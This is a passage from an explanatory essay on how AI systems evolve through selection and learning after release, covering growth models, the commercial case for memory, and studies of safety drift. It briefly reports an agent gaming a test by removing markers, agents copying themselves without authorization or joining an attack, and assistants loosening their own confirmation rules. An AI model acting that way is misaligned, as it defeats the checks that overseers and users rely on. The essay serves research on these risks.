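In Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behavior, and the adapted one outgrows the other. The population's regret eventually shrinks at a rate of 2Δ per generation, where Δ is the regret of the old mix (0.193 in the example). The theorem also shows that adaptation takes longer if the adapted lineage starts out rarer. In the example, making it ten times rarer adds about 12 generations. If no individual has the new mix at the start, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

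In Lamarckian evolution, the old lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap to the best mix and passes the improvement on. Regret then shrinks at a rate of −2 ln(1 − λ) per generation, regardless of how rare the adapted lineage is or whether one exists.

In agent-directed evolution, the old lineage generates *n* variants of itself before it learns. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum ρ, and an evaluator keeps the best one. This adds 2G_n(ρ) to the Lamarckian rate, where G_n(ρ) measures the expected progress of the best variant. More variants always increase the gain, but the gain is bounded if ρ is below 1.

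Lo and Zhao's main theorem ranks agent-directed evolution as the fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, provided that

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, inherited learning is slower in the long run than selection alone unless it closes more than 17.5% of the gap per generation. This happens because of a version of the hiding effect. As the old lineage improves, the adapted lineage loses its advantage, so selection has less to act on, and the population then adapts only as fast as it learns.

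In their simulations, the best mix moves from 0.4 to 0.6. The adapted lineage starts as one individual in 10,000, with λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5.

| Mechanism | Generations to remove 90% of the regret | Generations to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

When learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations to remove 99% of the regret, compared with 145 for selection alone.

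The advantage of agent-directed evolution depends heavily on the assumptions that a variant closes a quarter of the gap on average, that learning closes a tenth, and that no variant makes the behavior worse. With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the entire gain comes from the assumption that changes help. Real self-modification is less reliable. For example, the model that edited its own weights withdrew its edit in most of the reported sessions.

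Search also uses computation. If each variant adds 5% to a generation's base computation, adapting in the simulated case takes the least computation with five variants. When a variant can close at most a fifth of the gap, the best number falls to three, so an agent that minimizes computation searches less on harder problems.

### Search toward a wrong target

In all of these cases the evaluator's target is the best behavior. Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target, which also guides the agent's search and learning. Suppose the developer tests purchasing agents on faulty records in which A delivers 95% of the time, although the true figure is 80%. The lineage starts at f = 0.5, and search and learning together close half of the gap to 0.95 in each generation.

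| Generation | Share ordering from A | Regret according to the test | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.172 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.061 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.006 | 0.075 |
| Eventually | 0.95 | 0 | 0.140 |

The test result improves in every generation, but the true result improves for two generations and then gets worse. A developer who looked only at the test would not notice the decline. Lo and Zhao prove that the lineage approaches a wrong target as fast as it would the right one, and that generating more variants speeds this up. In the example, more variants would only bring the lineage to 0.95 sooner.

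An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

That agent found a weakness in its test by searching, a possibility the model leaves out. In the model, the target is wrong from the start, and more search brings the lineage to that target faster without making the final error larger. Lo and Zhao cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which stronger optimization against a learned measure of quality could widen the gap between the measure and true quality, so the model may understate the danger.

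Natural selection can correct the error, because it depends on which supplier actually delivers. The misled lineage never recovers, but the adapted lineage eventually replaces it. Smaller errors in the target do less harm per generation, so selection takes much longer to remove them. With a target of 0.95, the adapted lineage has an advantage of about 0.140 in logarithmic growth per generation. Once the misled lineage has settled at its target, an adapted lineage that makes up one in 10,000 of the population needs about 66 generations to grow to half. With a target of 0.78, its advantage is only 0.0012, and it needs about 7,700 generations. At one version every five hours, as with Composer, that would take more than four years.

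This correction requires a lineage that was never trained toward the wrong target, and Lo and Zhao assume that one exists. If every developer used the same faulty test, no such lineage might exist. The correction also requires that failing systems be copied less, which depends on whether market competition acts as selection.

### How far the assumptions hold

Lo and Zhao prove their results mathematically and illustrate them with simulations, but they do not test them on real AI lineages.

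When an agent has only two actions, a single number describes its behavior, and it can only be wrong by choosing A too often or too rarely. A real agent can change in countless ways, and finding a change that helps may take most of the effort.

The model also assumes that the environment's state is independent from one generation to the next, so yesterday's delivery doesn't help predict today's. If the same supplier delivered for long runs, copies that mostly ordered from whichever supplier delivered last would grow faster than any fixed mix.

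The assumption that conditions change only once matters most for inherited learning. Suppose instead that supplier A's probability of delivering alternates daily between 0.8 and 0.2. A lineage that closes half the gap each day and passes on the result eventually sends 60% of its orders to the supplier that was better the day before. Its regret is about 0.335 per day, compared with 0.193 for a lineage that always splits its orders evenly. Inherited lessons can therefore be worse than no lessons when conditions change quickly. Young beetles avoid this problem because they hatch without knowing what their parents learned.

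The best mix also depends on how much risk the copies share. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate in a companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization*, that if the state is common to all copies only half the time, the best share choosing A rises from 0.8 to 0.88. If every copy faces its own independent risk, always choosing A is best.

The model may underestimate the speed of improvement because it assumes that the effectiveness of learning and the reach of each variant stay constant. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that a self-improving system might also get better at improving itself.

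### Finishing a task or following a rule

Brennan and colleagues apply the same growth model to an agent whose task can conflict with a rule of conduct. An assistant asked to share a document can complete the task by sending it or follow the rule by withholding it. In each situation, humans reward sending with some probability, and the fastest-growing lineage sends documents with that same probability. It therefore never sends them in situations where humans never reward it.

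The fastest-growing lineage can behave badly. If careless users reward leaking a private document 10% of the time, that lineage leaks it 10% of the time. Brennan and colleagues accept that selection favors whatever the environment rewards, which may differ from what people ought to value.

They compare three policies.

- Task only: the agent always completes the task. This is the best policy in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the task is done. In their simulated human environment of 144 situations, such a lineage survives for only 1.6 generations on average.
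- Fixed weights: the agent weighs the value of the task against the importance of the rule. If the weight on the task is above zero, a sufficiently urgent request will almost always get the document sent, even where humans never reward sending it.
- Learning: the agent counts how often humans have rewarded each action in each situation. In the simplest version, it sends the document with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n), where *n* is the number of times the situation has come up and *k* is the number of times humans rewarded sending.

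Suppose humans have rewarded withholding a certain kind of document 100 times out of 100. The learning agent then sends it with probability 1/102, or about 1%. If the developer next trains the agent in a sandbox that always rewards sending, it takes 100 rewards for sending to raise that probability to one half.

Violations appear much sooner than the habit reverses. If an evaluator checks one decision each time the situation comes up, a first violation is more likely than not by the 12th check. After 1,000 human lessons, the sandbox needs 1,000 rewards to reverse the habit, but a first violation is more likely than not by the 37th check. If 100 copies run at once and the evaluator checks them all, then by the same formula a first violation is more likely than not by the fourth round of checks.

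An agent that gives more weight to recent experience loses the habit faster. If it moves a tenth of the way toward each new outcome, the sandbox reverses the habit within seven rewards, however many human lessons came before. But such an agent also keeps up better when human judgments change. This tradeoff is another form of the stability–plasticity dilemma.

A developer could instead prohibit the action outright, and no sandbox training could undo the prohibition. But in the model, if humans turn out to reward sending on 5% of occasions, the lineage that never sends dies out after 20 occasions on average.

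Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in their simulated environment. A network that predicted which action humans would reward, and replayed all its past experience, came close to the human frequencies, with a regret of 0.0011. Without replay, its regret was 0.13. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions had a regret of 1.1 even with replay, because they moved toward always taking the action humans rewarded more often. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

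In another companion paper, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine when selection favors AI systems that help people even though helping means they are copied less in the short term. Copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, and people then decide which systems to restore. If people preferentially restore the helpful ones, those systems give up some copying now in return for a better chance of being restored after a failure.

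This insurance is less effective if people misjudge which systems helped, or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. Judging systems also takes effort, but everyone benefits from the result, so selection tends to favor people who leave the judging to others. Even under strict control, strong penalties combined with imperfect checks can favor systems that only appear to comply. If people establish helpful behavior by restricting which systems can be deployed, that behavior gradually erodes after they lift the restrictions unless they keep rewarding it.

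## Whether competition rewards AI models that learn after release

Lo and Zhao's growth model assumes that successful systems leave more copies. In today's AI market, people make the copies. Developers decide which models to train and keep running, and customers decide which to pay for. Whether competition favors models that keep learning depends on those decisions, and researchers disagree about whether the decisions amount to natural selection in any useful sense.

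### Breeding and wild evolution

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two ways AI systems could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The researchers expect ecosystem conditions to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, which have appeared even in very simple systems in digital evolution experiments.

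The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had made a similar distinction a year earlier in *The Selfish Machine?*, a response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that market competition would make AI systems selfish. They accept that markets meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three minimal conditions for natural selection: products vary, customers make some product lines flourish, and new products descend from old ones. But dog breeding meets the same conditions, and breeders have made many dogs docile. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in competition with other models.

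Boudry repeated the argument in a commentary on *Evolvable AI*, calling AI domesticated and the danger overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding can go wrong too, because testers can only judge a complex system by its behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They conceded that this ability did not evolve, but thought it could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

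The strongest point about breeding in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* concerns what the breeder selects for. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make her harder to fence in. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people and escaping their control. Learning after release may also make a system harder to control, since a system that learns can move away from the behavior its developer selected.

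Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding the genetics. He adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is true of a frozen model over its own deployment, but less so of a model like Cursor's Composer. Cursor trains new versions on users' reactions, so an answer that users wrongly accept can influence the next version's weights, even if the model has no wish to deceive.

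A reader of Boudry's essay raised the harder case of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These agents were still domesticated by Boudry's criterion, because OpenAI continued to decide which models to train, and it paused some training afterward. Controlling a system's reproduction doesn't guarantee control over its behavior, and Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

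Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For the commercial question, though, breeder conditions are enough. Competition can favor models that learn, without any model copying itself, if three things hold:

1. AI products differ in how much they learn after release.
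2. Those differences affect which products customers choose or developers continue.
3. Later products inherit the ability to learn, because developers keep it or rivals copy it.

Copying by rivals makes the third condition easy to meet, but it also makes selection harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two assistants start with 1,000 customers each and gain no new ones. The one with persistent memory loses 5% of its customers a month, and the one without loses 10%. After a year they have 540 and 282 customers, so the assistant with memory has 66% of the market. If its rival copies the memory feature after three months, that share stops at 54%. Both assistants now have memory, although neither has gained much. Boudry and Friederich make the related argument that when companies borrow from each other, lineages become tangled and natural selection explains less.

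A feature can also spread without being useful. If the most capable model has memory, customers who want the capability get the memory too. Similarly, a gene can spread because it sits next to a beneficial one, which geneticists call hitchhiking. The popularity of assistants with memory is therefore weak evidence for the second condition.

### The commercial case for learning

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that models earn much less than they could because they can't learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a developer could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the problem, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next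 small task needs more training, while a person can learn such tasks from an explanation and some practice.

If a hypothetical custom training pipeline cost $50,000 and replaced one hour of work a week at $60 an hour, it would save $3,120 a year and take about 16 years to pay for itself. A model that learned the task from a few corrections could save money within weeks, even if it did the job slightly worse.

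Patel accepts that developers should teach common skills, such as using a web browser, once during training. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he takes AI companies' low revenue by comparison as a sign that the models lack something.

OpenAI's revenue has risen quickly since Patel wrote. Its annualized revenue was just over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. Customers evidently paid far more even though the models' weights mostly stayed fixed, which counts against a strong version of Patel's argument, in which fixed weights prevent large revenue. The growth doesn't show how much learning is worth, because memory and long contexts spread over the same period, and even $70 billion is tiny compared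 with total wages.

Surveys of businesses fit his argument but don't test it. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, of whom 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had contributed to their organization's earnings, about the same as the year before. The article attributes this to company knowledge that stays in a few experts' heads and never reaches the model, which then needs the same guidance again and again. But companies could fail to profit for other reasons, such as work that speeds up in one department and then waits for another.

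Startups now sell learning as a product.

- Devotion AI Labs builds models that learn how an organization works and use this to rewrite prompts before they reach a large commercial model.
- Noeri, which two Stanford professors founded, raised $110 million in November 2026. Its system adjusts the instructions, tools and skills around a model, and sometimes the model's weights.
- Trajectory, which retrains open models on customers' feedback, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million with a staff of 18, according to Inc. Russia. Harvey and Rogo use it to train models for analyzing contracts and valuing businesses.

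These investments show that some investors expect demand, but they don't show that customers are paying. The companies' descriptions are also sales material. Devotion, for example, says its approach uses fewer tokens, but the article gives no measurements.

### Will customers pay for it, or stay because of it?

Memory, long contexts and stored skills have spread. The 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how they work together. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as a 300-page book, and some models now accept more than a million tokens. Coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. Skills are folders of instructions that an agent opens only when they are relevant to the task. When the context fills up, the system replaces the record of hours of work with a summary of a few thousand tokens that lists the main decisions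 and remaining tasks.

Suppliers presumably build models that learn after release because they think customers care about it. Google offered memory first to Gemini's paying subscribers, which also suggests that it saw memory as a selling point. But the usual figures do not isolate the effect of learning on demand. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users include people with memory switched off. Cursor reported that users kept more of the retrained model's edits, which is closer to what a customer wants, but this does not show whether more of them renewed their subscriptions.

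Customers might also stay with a product because leaving is inconvenient. Someone whose assistant has two years of notes about their work would have to explain that work again to a new assistant. The supplier benefits from this even if the notes hardly improve the assistant's answers, so competition could favor memory that is hard to move over memory that is useful. Storing the notes as plain text makes this less likely, since customers could take them to another supplier.

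Patel doubts that data from use gives any company a lasting advantage. People predicted similar advantages from users' chats and from training data that models generate, but neither did much to reduce competition. He also expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants learn a lot from their work and the next thousand learn less. For example, if a lesson comes up in one deployment in 1,000, the chance that it has come up at least once is 63% after 1,000 deployments and above 99.99% after 10,000. Common lessons run out quickly, leaving those that are very rare or specific to one customer.

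### The commercial case against learning

Running separate weights for each customer is expensive. A provider normally loads one set of weights onto its chips and processes many users' requests together, which spreads the cost. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that this sharing stops working when each user's weights differ.

Suppose a server that holds a large model costs $20 an hour. If 1,000 customers share it, each pays two cents an hour. A customer with its own weights, available around the clock, pays for the whole server, $175,200 a year. A $20 monthly subscription can't cover that, but a large company might accept it, since a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year. The essay therefore predicts that learning in the weights will appear first where a provider can compute an update once and share it among many users, and later in large companies. Ordinary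 chat would mostly keep fixed weights. Adapters reduce the cost difference because customers can still share the main weights.

Text memory also takes computation each time a model reads it. If a company's agents read 50,000 tokens of notes at the start of each of 1,000 daily sessions, they process 50 million tokens a day before doing any work. Providers can reuse part of this computation between sessions, but a company that runs many sessions and rarely changes its notes may eventually spend less by training the notes into the weights.

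Privacy makes it harder to share lessons between customers. If a provider trains a shared model on one law firm's contracts, the model may reveal something about them to a rival firm. The provider can keep each firm's lessons separate, which brings back the expense that sharing avoids, or it can learn only what is safe to share. Devotion offers to run its system within the customer's own digital environment, and Noeri promises that customers keep ownership of their data and the models they develop. Privacy also limits Lamarckian inheritance, since lessons can pass from one version to the next for the same firm but not freely between firms.

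Some buyers want a system that stays the same. A bank that has checked how a model writes loan letters has a reason to want the same letters next month. Noeri sends every change to a person for approval, as in a code review, and Trajectory's founders say human control makes their approach safer than autonomous self-improvement. Letting customers inspect each step of learning favors changes to notes and instructions over changes to weights, because a manager can read a new instruction but not a million altered parameters.

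Testing is also harder, because many safety methods rely on a model's weights staying fixed after release. For instance, if a learned change in the weights alters what the model treats as harm, the model may stop refusing requests that it refused in the developer's tests.

Liability could reinforce these pressures. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, regulators set standards, and failures can be very expensive. Pan Am's legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. If customers could recover their losses when an agent learns a harmful habit, developers would have a reason to restrict what it can learn. But it may be hard to show whether the developer's training or the customer's data caused the habit. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI can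 fail in many more ways than an airplane and that its makers understand it less well.

These disadvantages apply mainly to learning that changes the weights or that nobody can inspect. They apply much less to learning in context, and only partly to notes that a customer can read and delete.

### Are memory and long contexts enough?

If models can learn well enough from their context, competition can favor learners without favoring models whose weights change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives arguments on both sides of whether they can. Engineers built airplanes without copying the way birds flap their wings, so an AI system might not need to learn the way a brain does. Contexts keep growing, and developers are training models to manage them. One method lets an agent open a separate branch for each subtask and keep only a summary of the result, which cuts the active context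 it needs to about a tenth.

The opposing argument is that a context is always finite and that the system may fail to find the right detail among millions of tokens. Each summary also loses information. In-context learning probably only recombines what the model already represents, while training the weights could create new abstractions.

The dispute is partly about what jobs require. A new employee who reads in a predecessor's notebook that a certain client pays late can act on it at once, but learning to recognize tumors in X-rays well takes practice as well as reading. Notes may be enough for facts and procedures but not for skills that are hard to put into words. Tests on small models don't settle this, since Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent improved mostly through replay in the context, while Fallah and colleagues' agent improved mostly through weight updates.

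Two readers' comments on these essays suggest that the choice may be too narrow. One, under the 2026 essay, argues that models mainly lack the right training data, because the books and documents they learn from rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. With many such examples in training, existing designs might learn much better during use. The other, under Patel's essay, suggests that a company could collect experience from tens of thousands of copies of a model, build training exercises from it and update the shared model. This system might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job faster. The commenter adds that it wouldn't work for fighting a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

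Some designs also fall between learning in context and learning in weights. Google's Titans has a small memory network that updates its own weights as it reads, mainly when the input is surprising. The largest Titans model tested had only 760 million weights. Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, has mentioned that future Gemini models could use Titans. But each user would need a separate memory network, which would make it harder to serve many users together.

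In December 2025, Patel forecast that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. The first prediction came true only in the loose sense in which companies now use the term. The commenter who described collective learning expects human-level learning sooner, because AI systems that speed up research could compress five to fifteen years of progress into one to three. Neither forecast includes a test for human-level learning, so it will be hard to tell which was closer.

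### Releasing new versions or learning in use

Developers can keep up with change by releasing new versions, which corresponds to adaptive tracking. Botero and colleagues found tracking where conditions changed slowly relative to a generation and animals had poor cues, and reversible plasticity where conditions changed fast and cues were good. They didn't test AI products, so applying their findings to them is an analogy. In this analogy, a generation is one version's deployment, and a developer can see what has changed and train for it instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

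The map leaves out an important difference between kinds of change. Some changes, such as a new tax law, affect every customer, and one new version of the model can handle them for everyone. Others, such as a change to one company's filing rules, affect only that customer, and no single version can suit all customers.

A simple formula separates the two. Suppose the best behavior for the average customer moves by *v* units a month, and a developer releases a version every *T* months that exactly suits the average customer on its release day. Individual customers' needs differ from the average with variance S². The average squared mismatch over the version's deployment is then

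v²T²/3 + S²

The first term comes from the lag between releases, and the second is the mismatch that no shared version can remove. The table uses invented values, with v = 1 and S² = 4. The last column assumes that learning during use removes three quarters of the mismatch.

| Time between releases | Mismatch from shared change | Mismatch from customer differences | Total without learning | Total with learning |
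|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 48 | 4 | 52 | 13 |
| 3 months | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 1 month | 0.33 | 4 | 4.33 | 1.08 |
| 5 hours | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With yearly releases, learning reduces the mismatch by 39 units, but a company that releases monthly without learning still does better than one that releases yearly with it. With monthly releases, learning reduces the mismatch by only 3.25 units. Frequent releases therefore make learning in use less valuable, but they can't reduce its benefit below three units, because that part comes from differences between customers. If customers were all alike, a company that released every five hours would gain nothing from learning.

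The advantage of learning also depends on how long each customer's requirements stay the same. An agent that learns a company's filing rules gains little if the rules change every week, which corresponds to a short *T* in the break-even calculation.

New models replace each other quickly. Patel says that the three leading companies take turns at the top every month or less, though this is an impression, not a count. The September 2026 rankings from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, fit this impression. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on September 7, and Claude Opus 5.5 led by the end of the month. Customers who always switch to the leader select for the best release, and they will value what an older model learned only if they can transfer it to the new one.

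This gives an advantage to systems that store what they learn outside the model. Noeri and Devotion both work with other companies' models, and Noeri says its system adapts as new models arrive. A customer could replace the frozen model every month and keep the accumulated notes and procedures. In evolutionary terms, the whole system would be the learner, even though the model inside it would remain a fixed strategy.

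Longer tasks also favor learning. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. If a task presented one similar choice every 15 minutes, GPT-4's tasks would end before a second choice came up, and GPT-5's would contain about 14. In the break-even table, 14 choices are enough for the learner to beat a fixed strategy that is right 70% or 80% of the time, but not one that is right 85% of the time. A 16-hour task would contain 64 choices, enough to beat the 85% strategy too.

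A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks mostly involve software and reasoning, and METR measures whether a model finishes them, not how much it learns along the way.

Even so, an agent must decide what to remember during a long task. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Claude Opus 4.5 could hold 200,000 tokens at once, and METR allowed it up to 8 million per task. An agent that used its whole allowance would process 40 times as much text as it could hold at once, so it would need to take good notes during the task, whether or not it kept them for the next one.

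### How to tell whether versions are becoming better learners

A higher score doesn't show that a model learns better. Suppose an older version solves 60% of a set of unfamiliar tasks at first and 75% after practice on similar ones, while its successor goes from 80% to 85%. The successor is more capable but a worse learner, because practice cut its failure rate by only a quarter, compared with more than a third for the older version. Competition may have selected for broad ability that makes learning less necessary.

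To find out whether newer models gain more from experience, testers would give successive versions the same sequence of tasks, with and without access to their earlier attempts, and compare what share of its failures each version avoids when it has that access. The tasks would have to be new to every version, since a later model may have seen older tests during training. Mirtaheri and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but with only one model, so their result can't show a trend across versions.

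Testers would also need to separate the model's effect from that of the system around it. If the newest model with the newest memory system learns more than older models with older memory systems, either could be responsible. Running each model with both the old and the new memory system would show which one improved.

A company could test whether customers select for learning by turning memory on for a random half of its new customers and comparing how many in each half are still paying a year later. If customers with memory stay longer only when they can't export their notes, they stay because leaving is inconvenient. If they stay longer even when they can take their notes to a rival, the memory itself is probably useful to them. Cursor and OpenAI have enough users to run this test but have commercial reasons to keep the result private.

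## How behavior drifts when AI agents learn from ordinary use

Behavioral drift is change in a deployed system's behavior caused by its accumulated experience. Text planted to mislead an agent can cause drift, but so can ordinary work. A company that compared customers whose assistant has memory with customers whose assistant doesn't would learn whether memory keeps people paying, but not whether it makes the assistant less careful.

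### Harmless tasks and less safe agents

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured how harmless experience affects an agent's safety. They gave agents a persistent memory and left the models' weights frozen. The memory held short lessons and procedures from earlier tasks. These tasks were all harmless, and took place either on realistic websites, such as shops and forums, or in a simulated household. For each new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant entries and read them along with its instructions.

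The researchers then tested the agents on three safety benchmarks: 100 harmful browser tasks from BrowserART, 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench, and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table shows the percentage of cases where each agent acted unsafely before and after it had a memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
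| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates rose, by an average of about 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench.

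In these experiments, the memory stopped growing before the safety tests began. Zhao and colleagues also tested agents whose memory kept growing. Unsafe behavior rose early and did not return to its starting level in any model. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

### Does learning change which model is safest?

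On Agent-SafetyBench, the seven models rank in the same order before and after learning. The order on BrowserART is also the same, except that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B start tied and end three points apart. Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it can be calculated from the table.

On SafeAgentBench, Qwen3-235B moves from sixth safest to third. Of the 21 pairs of models, 17 keep their order, three reverse and one becomes a tie. Two of the reversals rest on a difference of one task out of 269, with Qwen3-235B ending at 28.6% and GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B both ending at 29.0%. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B started less than a percentage point apart and ended almost eight points apart.

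The models therefore rank in much the same order before and after learning, but their scores before learning understate how often they act unsafely later. A buyer who accepted only models below 20% on BrowserART would have accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose to 23% once it had a memory. The choice of benchmark changes the order far more than learning does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the safest of the seven models on both web benchmarks and the least safe on household tasks, both before and after learning.

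### Why harmless experience has this effect

A longer context can make a model perform worse whatever the added text contains, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the retrieved experience with an equal length of extra instructions that added nothing new. Averaged over the five models in this test, the unsafe rate on BrowserART was 41% without memory, 53% with it, and 43% with the lengthened instructions. The corresponding averages on SafeAgentBench were 23%, 30% and 23%. Nearly all of the rise therefore came from the memory's content rather than its length.

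Zhao and colleagues explain that the stored experience shows how to get things done. An agent that has completed hundreds of harmless tasks has many examples of acting and none of declining. Mery and Kawecki's flies learned to avoid a fruit because it sometimes came with bitter quinine, but this agent's memory contains no bad experiences that would teach it to avoid a task.

In one household test, the agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved a stored lesson about first activating key components, such as lighting. The lesson makes sense for a lamp, but the agent cited it as a reason to light the candle.

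Three human annotators examined cases in which retrieved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the experience supplied either a general procedure or a step that is dangerous only in some settings. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience had mainly fixed the format of the agent's plan. Those agents had been safe partly because their plans didn't work, so some of the measured drift is a gain in competence.

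Retrieving more entries made agents less safe, even though every entry was harmless. In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine entries did consistently worse than those that retrieved one or three.

One remedy is to store refusals too. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and varied which responses to them were kept in memory. When the memory kept only completed harmful tasks, unsafe behavior rose steadily. When it kept refusals, alone or mixed with completed tasks, unsafe behavior rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. The cuckoo's host faces the same tradeoff, because guarding against the cuckoo's young can lead it to reject its own.

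### Assistants that edit their own rules

The agents in that experiment could store lessons but could not change their own instructions. Personal assistants such as OpenClaw keep their memory, instructions and rules for using tools in text files that they can edit. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw simulated 24-turn conversations about everyday matters, with no attacks in them. They then scored its edits to those files for changes that would let it ask for confirmation less often, use tools more freely, or act with fewer checks.

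Xu and colleagues found that the assistant's rules loosened with all four models they tried. For example, if a user in a hurry says "just send it", the assistant might record that this user doesn't want to confirm messages. The researchers also ran the same conversations with one planted instruction added. For Kimi K2.5, the average harm score was 4.5 without the planted instruction and 4.4 with it. For GPT-5.4, it was 5.5 in both cases. Most of the loosening therefore came from the ordinary conversation. However, the score measures the edits to the assistant's files, not how those edits changed its later behavior, and a language model wrote the conversations. The researchers report similar results with conversations based on real users' requests.

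*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affected agents' later actions. The agents worked for a fictional person whose emails, calendar, finances and health records filled 89 linked files. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first worked on tasks that rewarded efficiency or completeness, and could update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off learning and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. An otherwise identical agent that had never updated itself attempted the same tasks.

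Across all the task versions tested, the agents that had learned failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the agents that had not learned failed in 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the agent that had learned failed, and in 242 only the other agent did.

In the 720 tests that Das and colleagues selected, the learning agents failed 316 times and the agents without learning never did. These figures probably overstate the difference in ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for failures. They started with safety tasks that the agent without learning had passed, then rewrote them to find versions that only the learning agent would fail. This selection made the contrast almost inevitable, but the comparison does show that such failures exist and that ordinary feedback is enough to produce them.

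Updates to tools led to failures most often, in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for updates to instructions and 37% for updates to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, when it should have hidden them by default. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the fault was in the instructions or memory, but only 55% when it was in a tool, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harmful output.

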